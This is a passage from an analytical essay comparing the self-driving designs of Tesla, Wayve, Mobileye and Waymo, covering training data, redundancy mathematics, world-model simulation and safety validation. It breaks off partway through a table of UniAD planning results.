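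Another of his reasons is timing. Hand-written code takes longer when there are more objects to consider or when it follows a slower branch, whereas a network of fixed size does the same arithmetic for every frame. A car needs predictable response times, so this is an advantage over conventional planners, though a chain of fixed-size networks would have it too. Tesla's network may also lose this advantage. Elluswamy says that the model can work through a difficult situation in words before it acts, and that doing so everywhere would take too long, so response times would vary with the difficulty of the scene.

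### Two billion tokens in, two out

The design is hard to train because the input is far larger than the output. Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of video from a Tesla's cameras, together with the route and the car's own motion, comes to about two billion tokens, the small chunks of data that a network handles as single units. From these, the network has to produce about two tokens, for the next steering command and the next acceleration.

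The figure can be checked roughly. He gives seven or eight cameras of 5 megapixels each, and Nebot and Berrio Perez give 36 frames a second. With seven cameras:

7 × 5,000,000 pixels × 36 frames × 30 seconds ≈ 38 billion pixels

Two billion tokens would then mean about 19 pixels per token, an unusually small patch slightly larger than 4 by 4. Networks that process images as tokens commonly use patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which would give about 150 million tokens. When Elluswamy repeated the two billion figure in 2026, he called it an illustration, not the exact configuration. His point still holds, because going from 150 million tokens to two is also a drastic reduction.

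The reduction is dangerous because, among so many inputs, some will match the driver's actions by coincidence. Elluswamy gives the example of a network that brakes because tree branches are shaking. Pomerleau had seen a small version of this problem when ALVINN steered by the ditch. The blogger qwagrox makes it the main objection to Tesla's design and offers a subtler case. Drivers often brake just after the brake lights of the car in front come on, although the real reason may be a red traffic light further ahead. A network that has learned to follow the brake lights could stop hard needlessly when the driver in front brakes by mistake. The same network might swerve round a sheet of black plastic because it looks like a puddle. These examples are hypothetical, and qwagrox tested no system, but the mechanism is well known.

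A network given a long video history can also score well on recordings by continuing whatever the car is already doing, yet still drive badly. LeCun's group avoided this problem by giving DAVE images from only one moment. Elluswamy acknowledges a similar problem when he warns that open-loop performance "might look amazing" without carrying over to the road.

Tesla's main remedy is data from its customers' cars, which, according to his post, generate the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, or about 4.4 million hours. Tesla had shipped its self-driving software to 1.3 million vehicles by June 2026, and each would have to drive more than three hours a day to reach that total. The figure is plausible if it covers every connected Tesla, including those that people drive themselves, because 4.4 million cars driving an hour a day would be enough.

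Tesla cannot store that much video, as Elluswamy says, and most of it shows uneventful driving, so the company keeps a small selection. Some clips come from cars running small networks that detect particular situations, and others come from moments when the model's prediction differed from what happened. A shaking branch may coincide with braking in a few clips, but it is unlikely to do so across a varied set. Variety therefore helps more than volume to keep the model from learning such coincidences. It helps less when a misleading cue accompanies the right action almost everywhere, as brake lights do.

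### What Tesla has shown and what it asserts

Tesla's talks, posts and release notes describe its system's inputs, outputs and general method, but the two talks do not give the network's size, its loss function, or how much of its skill comes from imitation and how much from reinforcement learning. Outside researchers cannot repeat the training or compare the network with a modular system trained on the same data.

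According to the talks, engineers can prompt the network for outputs besides steering and acceleration, including a map of occupied space, other objects, traffic lights, signs, road boundaries and an explanation in ordinary language. It can also reconstruct the scene in three dimensions as many small, soft-edged blobs, a method known as Gaussian splatting. An engineer can rotate the scene to check whether the network got the shape of a parked car right. Elluswamy calls all these outputs "auxiliary". In a modular pipeline, the planner acts on the object list, so a truck missing from the list explains a bad plan. Tesla's network can list the truck correctly and still steer badly, because the controls do not depend on the list.

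Even so, he says that the extra outputs help the network predict the right controls. A large network can learn little from two control values alone, and much more when it must also predict things like where the road boundaries are. Tesla removed human-defined concepts from the path between camera and steering wheel but kept them as training targets.

Elluswamy's most impressive claims rest on selected videos. In one, the car ahead spins towards a barrier, and the Tesla brakes at about 4 metres per second squared before the other car hits the barrier and bounces back into the Tesla's path. When the Tesla braked, the other car was still moving away from its lane, so a simple collision check would not have triggered braking. The video shows that the network can react to more than the other car's current direction of travel, but not how often it does so or how often it brakes for a car that is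 merely changing lanes. A separate prediction network that had learned from similar crashes might also have predicted the bounce.

The same holds for his statement that Tesla first shipped the software in China with "literally zero China data". The videos show cars reversing along mountain tracks to let others pass, which is hard driving. But Tesla chose the clips, a human was supervising, and without a count of interventions per mile nobody can tell how much worse the software drove in China.

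Elluswamy considers evaluation the hardest part. A car can drive for a year without a problem and then have one failure that stops the programme. He argues that a single network helps because engineers can train on all the difficult cases at once, whereas in a modular system one fix tends to break something else. This is doubtful, because retraining a single network can unintentionally change any of its behaviour, and he says in the same passage that Tesla needs good tests to catch such regressions.

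Tesla's main tool for those tests is a world model, a learned model that predicts or generates how a scene will unfold. The driving network takes in a scene and outputs an action. The world model takes in the recent scene and an action, and generates what all eight cameras would record next. Engineers can connect the two to run a closed-loop test in generated video. They can replay an old incident where the software passed too close to a pedestrian and check whether the new version leaves more room. They can also make a car in a harmless recording cut across the Tesla's path. The test is only as good as the generated world, and the world model learns from the same kind of fleet data as the driving network, so both have had little to learn from where the fleet has recorded few crashes.

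In the car, two chips each run a copy of the networks and compare results. If one chip fails, the other can drive. But because both run the same networks, they will tend to make the same mistakes, such as misjudging a puddle.

### Wayve's driver for many cars

Wayve agrees with Tesla about the software, but it doesn't build cars or insist on using only cameras. Kendall accepts that cameras can reach human-level driving but wants radar and lidar to prevent accidents that people can't avoid by sight alone. Wayve trains its network on recordings from many vehicles with different sensors, so that carmakers can license it for vehicles that already have their own sensors.

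All of Wayve's customers share one large base model. Engineers then adapt it to a particular sensor layout and shrink it to fit the chip in the car. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that the base model takes more than 99% of the cost, time and effort. If that is right, each additional carmaker costs Wayve very little, and the recordings from each can improve the driving system for the others.

For carmakers, the best argument for a single network may be that it is easier to adapt to new regions and vehicle models. Dickmann (2025), an engineer with two decades in driver assistance who worked on a well-known Mercedes-Benz demonstration in 2013, writes in *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg* that classical systems produced impressive demonstrations but then spread slowly. He says this was because engineers had to redo parts of the software and of the safety case, the structured argument that a system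 is acceptably safe, for every new region or vehicle model. A shared network reduces the software work, but it is less clear whether it reduces the work on the safety case, since someone still has to show that the adapted network is safe in the new car.

Wayve emphasizes world models more than Tesla does. Its first, in 2018, had 100,000 parameters and generated road images of 30 by 3 pixels. Wayve used it as a simulator to train a driving policy by reinforcement learning. Its current world model, GAIA, generates multi-camera video and lets engineers specify the scene and the other road users. Kendall says that such models "recombine" and magnify recordings rather than replace them.

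He also credits world models with a kind of reasoning. At a turn with a blocked view, Wayve's car creeps forward until it can see and then completes the turn, and in fog it slows down. Wayve wrote no rule for either behaviour. But human drivers do both, so a network could have learned them by imitation. To show that the world model is responsible, Wayve would have to compare networks trained with and without one.

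Wayve uses language in training as well. Its Lingo model is a vision-language-action model, a network that is built on a pretrained vision-language model and outputs driving actions. Lingo can also answer questions about the drive. When Kendall spoke to Sequoia Capital in 2025, Lingo was still too large to run on the computers in ordinary cars.

### New cities and new countries

Wayve's most distinctive claim is that its system can drive in places it has not seen. According to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, the first system learned from less than 40 hours of driving around Cambridge and could soon drive round the block. By late 2025, Kendall was claiming that Wayve had driven in more than 500 cities in a year.

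*Driving Change* (Fabris, 2025), a set of slides by a Wayve executive, gives more detail about an earlier tour of 90 cities in three months. According to the slides, 14% of the cities did not appear in Wayve's training data, and Wayve had only limited recordings from partners for another 47%. So Wayve had more than limited data for the remaining 39%, or roughly 35 cities, before it arrived.

A new country takes more preparation. Kendall says that when Wayve expanded from Britain to the United States, it needed hundreds of hours of local driving to come within 10% of its best performance. It needed much less in Germany because the network had already learned to drive on the right, although it had to unlearn turning right at a red light. In Tokyo, Wayve gave journalists rides in a Nissan, a car that was also new to it, four months after it first drove there. By Kendall's account, safety and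 smoothness carried over almost unchanged, and the difficulties were with signs, local rules and navigation.

This is more informative than Tesla's claim about China because it relates a quantity of data to a level of performance. It is also plausible, since physics and pedestrians are similar everywhere, while road signs differ. But the measure is not given, so "within 10%" could refer to interventions, a score in simulation or something else, and the best performance is also unknown. The number of cities is even weaker evidence, because a car with a safety operator can visit any number of cities regardless of how often the operator has to step in.

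Outsiders who have ridden in the cars report good driving and some limits. Near Stuttgart, on a freezing December morning, Dickmann watched a Wayve car make a tight left turn in an old town with parked cars on the street and an oncoming delivery van. The car slowed early, kept right and did not force the van to brake. Dickmann had been sceptical before the ride but was cautiously optimistic afterwards. The route had no heavy rain, snow or low sun, the conditions that trouble cameras most, and he had too little time with Wayve's staff to discuss how to build a safety case for an opaque network.

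Tech Brew (2025) describes a construction worker in Detroit gesturing to a Wayve car about how to proceed. A single network could in principle learn to respond to such a gesture, but in this case the safety operator gestured back, took over and drove on.

### Wayve's safety parts and its customers

Kendall describes his system as one end-to-end network. He told Sequoia Capital that combining a learned driver with a rule-based one often gives "the worst of both worlds". But Wayve's system diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", which is hard to reconcile with one network doing everything. Shirouzu reported for Reuters in July 2026 that Wayve's driving engine produces a "safety map" of the traffic situation and identifies safe paths for the vehicle.

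Wayve has given safety its own place in the design, but neither term makes clear how the safety part works. It could be a learned component that Wayve trains with the rest, in which case Kendall's description needs only a small correction. It could also be a separate check that can reject a path, which would bring Wayve closer to the hybrids he criticises. His other remarks are consistent with both. He says that Wayve cannot simply add data and hope that errors disappear, and that it needs an architecture that is both learned and "functionally safe". Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice-president of AI, objects specifically to pre-programmed safety logic, which he thinks becomes brittle in situations nobody foresaw. So the dispute may be over whether the safety part should be written by engineers or learned in training.

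Wayve's customers are interested but not yet fully at ease. Nissan plans to put Wayve's software in its Elgrand van in Japan during the year to March 2028. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, told Shirouzu that the system was the "most advanced" but that it was hard to see how it makes decisions. Mercedes-Benz signed a production agreement in September 2026, with integration to start within two years. *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars within 2 years* (Lambert, 2026) points out that the announcement named no models or SAE level. That month, Uber and Wayve also launched a robotaxi service in London.

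These contracts show that large carmakers think the technology is worth buying, but they are not independent judgements of its safety. In a statement on Wayve's 2026 funding round, Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan lists Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Stellantis and Uber among the investors. The cars due in 2027 will also start with supervised driving, where a human corrects the network's mistakes.

### The bitter lesson

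Elluswamy ends the post's list of reasons by claiming that Tesla is on the correct side of "the bitter lesson", a phrase from a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use ever more computation eventually outperform others by a large margin. Researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding into their programs, such as how strong players think about chess or how the vocal tract forms speech. This was satisfying and helped at first, but then progress levelled off, and programs that relied on large-scale search or learning overtook theirs. Sutton found this pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

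In driving, the built-in understanding is the list of boxes, the parked-vehicle thresholds and the penalty for puddles. The history so far fits his argument quite well. PilotNet could only steer, but much larger networks trained on far more data now drive across cities. Kendall makes the same comparison with language models and game-playing programs.

But Sutton compared general methods with hand-built knowledge, not one network with several. Components that a company trains together can also make use of more data and computation. The bitter lesson therefore favours Tesla's single network over its own version 11, but it is a much weaker argument for Tesla's approach over Waymo's.

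His examples also come from fields where mistakes do little harm. A Go program can lose a million games against itself and learn from each one, because the rules of Go provide a perfect simulator. A car cannot learn by crashing, and its simulator is a learned approximation. Kendall acknowledges this limit when he says that a perfect simulator would amount to solving self-driving. He also thinks that scaling up Wayve's present approach would eventually produce a car that can drive anywhere, but that doing it with data alone would be neither economically nor technically feasible.

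Rare events cause a further problem, because ordinary training minimises an average. Suppose one recording in ten million shows a child running out from behind a bus, and the network's error on it is 100 times its usual error. That recording contributes about 0.001% of the total loss:

100 ÷ (9,999,999 + 100) ≈ 0.00001

Training will hardly respond to a scene as rare as a child stepping out from behind a bus. If engineers pick out such scenes until they make up one recording in a thousand, and each counts 100 times as much as an ordinary recording, their share of the training signal rises to 100 ÷ (999 + 100), or about 9%. That is enough to push the network strongly towards handling them correctly. Tesla's large fleet makes such scenes easier to collect. At an average of 30 miles an hour, its 4.4 million hours of driving a day cover about 130 million miles, so an event that happens once in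 ten million miles happens about 13 times a day. A company with a hundred test cars might wait years for one. Somebody still has to decide that children behind buses matter more than empty motorways, and write the trigger that finds them. Human knowledge has therefore moved from the planner to the selection of data, where it is easier to add and extend.

The lesson is also about the long run, and it gives no timeline. A researcher can accept a worse chess program for ten years in the hope of a better one later, but a robotaxi company has to be safe on the day it removes the driver. A hand-written limit on following distance also differs somewhat from the chess knowledge Sutton had in mind. Engineers add it to contain the damage when the planner is wrong, and it may not improve the car's driving on an ordinary day. A company could drop the limit on Sutton's advice only after showing that the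 planner's mistakes had become rare enough, and training on more data would not be enough to show that.

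## The case for separate, redundant components: Mobileye

Mobileye agrees with Tesla and Wayve that a self-driving car's safety depends on rare events, but it doubts that training one network on more data is enough to handle them. Its design separates sensing, planning and acting, gives the car more than one way to detect each hazard, and uses hand-written rules to combine the results. Most of the published argument comes from Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's co-founder and chief executive, and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, its chief technology officer.

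### Compound AI

Mobileye calls its design a compound AI system, meaning several specialised models joined by interfaces and hand-written code. *Autonomous decisions* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2024) explains the idea with ChatGPT. When a user asks it to multiply 3,456 by 3,678, it writes a short program to do the multiplication and puts the result into a sentence. Driving involves similar calculations. A car that is 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has three seconds before contact, and a network doesn't need to learn division from recordings to calculate that. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) also says engineers should write down Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the company's formulas for safe driving, rather than leave it to training.

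Mobileye's position has softened. In 2023, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?* called end-to-end learning "neither necessary nor sufficient". Their *Driving The Long Tail*, published in May 2026, says the bitter lesson "isn't wrong", but that the way a company scales matters as much as the amount. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail*, published the same day, describes end-to-end models as components of the larger system.

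More of the system is now learned, too. Perception was already learned in 2024, when Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz's *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* presented a network that turns 32 camera images directly into a list of objects. The main change since then is in planning. *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (Mobileye, 2026) describes a driving policy that learns by self-play, in which simulated cars, buses and pedestrians interact on real road layouts. Mobileye had used reinforcement learning for driving policy years earlier, but it now claims to run billions of simulated hours overnight. This is possible because the planner takes in a list of objects and lanes, so the simulator doesn't have to generate video. The drawback is that the planner encounters perception errors in simulation only if engineers add them.

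Mobileye has also added a vision-language model that interprets unusual scenes and gives the planner "structured semantic guidance". The model runs slowly and does not output a trajectory. A faster system controls the car and contains the safety checks, so a mistake by the language model should lead to an awkward decision rather than a crash.

### The 2016 proof

The oldest part of Mobileye's case is a short mathematical argument. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) compares a system trained as a whole with one divided into parts whose outputs people can interpret.

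They began with testing. If a car fails in one scene in a billion, engineers have to watch about a billion scenes to see one failure. With far fewer, they cannot tell this car from one that fails twice as often. A system that engineers can test only as a whole therefore needs at least that many scenes, and training it probably takes many more.

Now suppose that the car hits another vehicle only if a camera detector and a radar detector both miss it. Then:

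chance that both miss ≤ c × chance that the camera misses × chance that the radar misses

The number c describes how much a miss by one detector raises the chance of a miss by the other, and it is 1 if their misses are independent. Engineers can test each detector on every vehicle in view, including those that pose no danger. If neither detector misses anything in a million labelled scenes, the paper's formula puts each detector's miss rate below about 1.5 in 100,000, with 95% confidence that both limits hold. If c is also 1, the chance that both detectors miss is below about one in 4.6 billion. A test of the whole system with no failures in the same million scenes would only put its failure rate below about one in 83,000.

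Intermediate labels can also reduce the data needed for training. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz give the example of an agricultural vehicle at the side of the road. Human drivers pass it without reacting, so a network that learns only from their steering and braking learns almost nothing about it. A network also trained to mark every vehicle gets a useful example. If a tractor stands beside the road in one recording in 10,000 but blocks the lane in one in a million, the labels give the network about 100 times as many examples of tractors.

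The proof depends on three assumptions, including that c is close to 1 and that a detector misses dangerous vehicles no more often than other vehicles. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua defended the latter by arguing that dangerous vehicles are close and that rare types are more often beside the road than in front of the car. The point about rare types is reasonable for tractors, but the main example in their 2026 post is a motorcyclist who has fallen in the road, and a car would hardly ever see one anywhere else.

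They also assumed that the system almost never fails when all its parts work, and gave a burst tyre as an exception. But hazards that nobody built a part to handle are also exceptions, and they are the main worry about hand-designed systems.

The proof supports redundancy as much as readable components. Two separate single-network drivers would have an equally low joint failure rate if their errors were independent and the car had some way to choose between them.

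### How far newer training methods weaken the argument

Pretraining and auxiliary losses (training targets besides the driving output) remove much of the modular system's advantage in training data. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz themselves described a network with separate outputs for the controls and the surrounding objects, which is still end-to-end but learns from the tractor at the roadside. Tesla uses both pretraining and auxiliary outputs. The advantage in testing is harder to remove. Engineers can measure how often Tesla's network misses a vehicle, but its controls do not depend on the object list, so that miss rate sets no limit on how often the car crashes.

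Recent theory also suggests a smaller training advantage, though for models that reach an answer through a series of steps, as language models do. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that if the training data show every step, the number of examples needed does not grow with the number of steps. If the data show only the final answer, it grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. Fifty steps might need about fifty times as many examples, which is a large increase but not an exponential one. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) also notes that some simple models are computationally hard to train from final answers, even with enough data.

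Learning the intermediate steps can also be harder than learning only the final answer. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case in which the steps take many examples to learn but the final answer takes none, because every candidate rule leads to the same answer. Similarly, a car that should stop for any large object in its lane does not have to learn to tell a sofa from a refrigerator.

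Mobileye now relies more on a different argument. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, start from the fact that many traffic scenes have several right answers, while a recording shows only one. Even a network that already handles common scenes correctly therefore keeps receiving random corrections from them. Over T training steps, a rare scene with probability p pushes the network in the right direction about p × T times. The random corrections add up to about √(T ÷ d), where d is the number of dimensions in the input. The useful signal exceeds the noise only if:

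T > 1 ÷ (d × p²)

A scene that is ten times rarer therefore needs 100 times as much training. The derivation uses a very small network and made-up data in which 90% of the examples have a label chosen by coin toss, so it cannot predict how much data a real car needs. It does give a good reason for intermediate labels, because "Is there a pedestrian?" usually has one right answer, while "What should the car do?" often has several. This holds whether the planner reads the labels or the network only trains on them.

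Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say their analysis does not rule out end-to-end learning, and they accept that auxiliary tasks, pretraining, simulation and the search for rare events in fleet data strengthen the signal. Mobileye's tool for this, Meteor, is an AI agent that looks for patterns in a model's mistakes. In one example, it suggests that a detector overlooks pedestrians whose legs are hidden. It then searches millions of hours of recordings for similar pedestrians, checks whether the detector misses them too, and sends those scenes back for training. If there are too few, another tool generates synthetic ones. Tesla or Wayve could use the same method on a single network, although a missed pedestrian is easier to label than a poor trajectory.

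How long such repairs take depends on how many rare faults exist. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz imagined a car with 1,000 different faults, each of which causes a failure once in a billion hours. Together they cause one failure per million hours, and engineers must fix 900 of them to reach Mobileye's target of one per ten million. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimated that this would take about three years with a million cars each driving an hour a day. The expected time is actually more than six years, because each fix makes the next failure take longer to appear. With the 4.4 million hours of driving a day that Tesla claims, it would take about 17 months. Nobody knows whether a real system has 1,000 such faults or far more.

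### Common driving and correct driving

Mobileye's other objection to imitation is that it teaches a car what drivers usually do, and drivers are often wrong. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz say it prefers "common & incorrect" over "rare & correct". For example, most drivers slow down at a stop sign without stopping completely. If eight in ten do this, a network that reproduces their behaviour perfectly will roll through 80% of the time, and one that always takes the likeliest action will never stop completely.

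Developers can remove bad examples from the training data, as Elon Musk says Tesla did with rolling stops. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, who cite his account, reply that this only moves the hand-written code from the car to the data selection, where bugs may be harder to find. Their argument does not show that careful selection fails, and *OpenLongTail* (Liu et al., 2026) found that adding synthetic recordings of rare events significantly improved how a driving model handled such events in closed-loop tests.

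Developers can also train or test against a standard other than the recorded driver. *WOD-E2E* (2025), a Waymo data set, scores a planned path by how well it matches the preferences of human raters. A full stop can then score higher than the rolling stop in the recording. Reinforcement learning can also reward the full stop, and Mobileye notes in its slides that language-model developers use human feedback for a similar purpose. Mobileye's criticism therefore applies to plain imitation, not to end-to-end training in general.

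### Two channels and shared mistakes

Mobileye said in *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) that it was developing two completely separate self-driving systems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar. It said that many companies combine their sensors into one model of the scene, whereas each of its own systems has to build a full model by itself.

Suppose the camera channel and the radar-lidar channel each miss one hazard in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both channels miss one hazard in a million. But if radar and lidar miss a tenth of the hazards that the cameras miss, both channels miss one hazard in 10,000. This modest overlap makes joint misses 100 times as common, so c in the 2016 proof would be 100. The paper's numerical example used 1.1.

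Using different sensors makes some shared errors less likely, because darkness affects a camera much more than a radar. It does not help when a child is completely hidden behind a van. Training can also introduce shared errors. Mobileye generates many of its labels automatically, using an offline system that has better sensors and can look ahead in the recording. If that system labels the data for both channels and overlooks some type of object, both channels may learn to ignore it.

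A single network could take in all the sensors instead, but Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz argue that it may never learn to use them fully. In their mathematical example, two signals are easy to interpret, like radar and lidar, and one is hard, like the camera. The network quickly learns to use an easy signal and then makes few errors, so training does little to teach it the hard one. If each sensor fails once in 1,000 cases, learning to use the camera takes about 1,000 times as long as it would if the camera were the only input. The example is constructed, and developers could avoid the problem by pretraining the camera part of the network separately.

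### Primary, guardian and fallback

Separate channels will sometimes disagree. If the car brakes whenever any one of three sensors detects a hazard, it brakes needlessly about three times as often as it would with one sensor, as Shashua pointed out in a talk summarised in Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*. A two-out-of-three vote is better because it reduces both missed hazards and false alarms. But voting works only for yes-or-no decisions. Three systems that estimate where the lane runs may give three different answers, with no majority.

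In Mobileye's solution, the primary system estimates the lane's position, the guardian system checks whether that estimate is valid, and the fallback system makes its own estimate. The car uses the primary's estimate if the guardian accepts it, and the fallback's otherwise.

The result is wrong in three cases:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it.
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is also wrong.
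- The primary is right, the guardian rejects it by mistake, and the fallback is wrong.

Each case requires two errors. If every system fails independently with probability ε, the total is:

ε² + ε²(1 − ε) + ε²(1 − ε) = 3ε² − 2ε³

This is exactly the error rate of a two-out-of-three vote. When ε is one in 1,000, the vote is wrong about three times in a million. If an hour of driving counts as one trial, Mobileye could reach its target of one failure in ten million hours with systems that each fail about once in 5,500 hours. The design is attractive in practice because engineers can measure a rate like that on the road.

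The figure depends on its assumptions. If the guardian wrongly accepts a tenth of the primary's errors, those errors alone cause one failure in 10,000 cases. A weaker fallback raises the failure rate less. If it fails once in 100 cases while the other two systems each fail once in 1,000, the total rises from three failures in a million to about 21 in a million.

The guardian's false alarms can also make the car less useful, especially if the fallback is to stop. *The Safety Shell* (2023) criticizes a related design, which compares different perception systems, because many harmless differences between them can trigger a stop. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which lets a driver look away from the road under certain conditions, requires more agreement before it uses its fallback. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), it normally follows a channel that combines all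 the sensors. It switches to a safe fallback path only if the car violates at least two safety limits, each calculated from a different sensor channel.

### What a hand-chosen interface leaves out

The most serious objection to Mobileye's design is that the planner can respond only to what engineers chose to describe. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz concede this and call it bias, the error from a model too limited to represent reality. They think the bias is worth accepting for lower variance, the error from fitting the training data too closely. They add that a single network also has bias, because it has to fit on the car's computer.

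Mobileye also cites Waymo as "clear evidence" that the bias of an engineered system can be small enough for safe driving. The example only partly supports Mobileye's case, because Waymo's planner does not rely solely on a human-defined list.

Mobileye's more direct answer is to add a subsystem that bypasses the list. Its perception network has an extra output that produces control commands straight from the images, in effect a small end-to-end driver inside the compound system. The 2024 slides call this acceptable as a "low MTBF redundant component", meaning one that fails fairly often. Whether it recovers the lost information depends on when the car uses its commands. Suppose it serves as the fallback when the car is waiting behind the double-parked truck and the truck's driver waves it past. The end-to-end output might respond to the wave, but waiting is safe, so the guardian would accept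 the primary's plan and the car would stay where it is. The newer vision-language model could help by passing information about the gesture to the planner, as long as Mobileye's engineers have included such a message in its structured guidance.

Mobileye had not yet tested these answers in regular driverless service when Shashua announced in July 2026 that he would step down as chief executive. He told Bloomberg, in *Mobileye Founder Stepping Down as CEO After Volatile Run* (2026), that "no open scientific problem" remained in the company's software. Globes' *Only Tesla and Mobileye have both autonomous vehicles and robots* quoted him as saying Mobileye was "very close to taking out the driver", with a first commercial robotaxi launch planned with Volkswagen in Florida by the end of the year.

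## The case for components trained together: Waymo

Waymo agrees with Tesla that hand-written descriptions of traffic scenes leave out too much. "There's a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer," Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI. Waymo also agrees with Mobileye that engineers and software must be able to check what a system has perceived. Its design therefore uses several learned components that exchange vectors and learn from the same driving errors. The components also output objects and lanes in a readable form.

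### The three components

Waymo outlined this design, which it calls the Waymo Foundation Model, in December 2025. It has three components:

- The sensor fusion encoder provides fast reactions. It combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects, their properties and learned vectors.
- The driving VLM, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes from camera images. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, and fine-tuned it on driving. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle on a road where the lanes are still clear. The geometry suggests driving on, but the VLM can signal that the car should turn round or take another route.
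- The world decoder uses the output of both. It predicts what other road users will do, produces a detailed map, and generates trajectories for the car along with signals for validating them.

With the double-parked truck, the encoder would supply the truck's exact position, and the VLM might recognise that the driver's wave means "go". The decoder would then weigh both against the oncoming car. The VLM's output is only advisory because Waymo has found such models too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space. These limits are acceptable for a truck that stands still for ten minutes, but the car has to rely on the encoder if a child runs out from behind it.

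Suppose that, in training, a recorded driver gave the truck extra room because its door was starting to open, but the decoder's path did not. Backpropagation adjusts the decoder, then passes the error back through the vectors to the encoder and the VLM. Over many such recordings, the encoder's vector for a parked vehicle may come to represent the door's angle, even though nobody added a field for it. Understanding AI suspects that the encoder resembles MoST, an earlier Waymo research system that learned a vector for each object, but Waymo has not published enough detail to confirm this. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) lists "multi-stage training" among the model's features, so Waymo probably does not train all the components together from the start.

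### Why the objects stay readable

The decoder could in principle work from the vectors alone. Waymo gives three reasons for also producing explicit objects and road elements: checking the car's plans as it drives, running large simulations efficiently, and scoring the results. All three rely on quantities that a program can measure, such as the gap between a planned path and a box marked "truck". Software cannot calculate that gap from vectors whose meaning nobody knows. In the car, a separate validation layer checks every trajectory the driving model proposes.

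Readable objects also let engineers test the encoder on its own by checking whether it found what they know was in a scene. In *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, Phil Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, told Yoshida that transparency requires a layer in the middle that people can "wiretap". Components alone do not provide such a layer, since the vectors passing between them may be as hard to read as the inside of a single network. Bosch, a German car-parts supplier, also trains separate perception, fusion and planning blocks together. Yoshida reports that its technology chief had no clear answer when someone at a conference asked how interpretable the interface between the blocks was.

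Engineers can read the objects that Waymo's encoder outputs, but the decoder also receives the vectors, so the plan may depend on information that isn't in the object list.

### Teachers, students, simulator and critic

The full model is too large to run in a car. According to Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026), the vehicle makes all its driving decisions within milliseconds on its own computer, the latest version of which processes data from 13 cameras as well as lidar and radar. Waymo has increased the computer's power 20-fold in eight years but still has to shrink its models.

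Waymo first adapts the foundation model into three large "teachers": one that drives, one that simulates traffic and one that judges driving. It then distils each teacher into a "student", a smaller network trained to reproduce the teacher's outputs. A student can learn more from a teacher than from a recording of human driving. If the recorded driver waited behind the truck, plain imitation treats waiting as the only right answer. A teacher might assign a 60% probability to waiting and 40% to pulling out, and the student can learn both numbers from one scene. This would reduce the noise that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua attribute to recordings with only one answer. Waymo says distillation gives its students "much better scaling laws", meaning larger gains from more data and computation, but it gives no figures.

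The simulator and the critic then improve the driver in two loops. In the inner loop, the driver trains in simulation by reinforcement learning. The simulator can track traffic as a compact list of objects and generate camera and lidar data from it when a test needs them. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* reports that Waymo has also introduced the Waymo World Model, a generative simulator for events its cars have never recorded, such as a tornado.

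The outer loop starts with driving on the road. If a car waited behind the truck long after the oncoming lane had cleared, the critic could flag the delay. Waymo would then generate a better response, train the driver on it and use the critic to check the new version in simulation. Waymo releases the new version to the public only after a separate safety review. Waymo's driverless mileage now far exceeds its manually driven mileage, so most of the driving that feeds this loop comes from the system itself.

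Waymo warns that without a good critic the driver risks "grading its own homework", but its driver, simulator and critic all come from the same foundation model. If that model misclassifies a hand signal, the driver may respond wrongly, the simulator may show other cars responding in the same way, and the critic may rate the response as correct. Mobileye's redundant channels have a similar weakness if both are trained on labels from the same system. Waymo partly compensates with expert judgement and feedback from riders and communities, but it does not report how often the critic misses a mistake that people catch.

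### UniAD: an open test of joint training

Waymo has not published results comparing its model with and without joint training. The best-known open evidence comes from *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced UniAD and released its code.

UniAD turns images from several cameras into a map-like grid of learned features seen from above. Four modules then track vehicles, identify lanes, forecast each vehicle's path, and forecast which parts of the grid will be occupied, and a planner comes last. The modules pass information mainly through "queries", learned vectors that each represent one thing, such as a vehicle or a lane. Engineers can decode the queries into readable objects, but the next module receives the vectors themselves. To make training more stable, Hu and colleagues first trained the tracking and mapping modules for six passes through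 the data, then trained everything together for another 20.

They compared several versions of the system by the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's, and by how often the planned path would have hit something:

| Version | Distance from human path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| All tasks, as separate outputs from shared features | 1.154 m | 0.941% |
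| Planner fed by tracking, mapping and path forecasts | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| Full UniAD, with occupancy forecasts added | 1.004 m | 0.430% |

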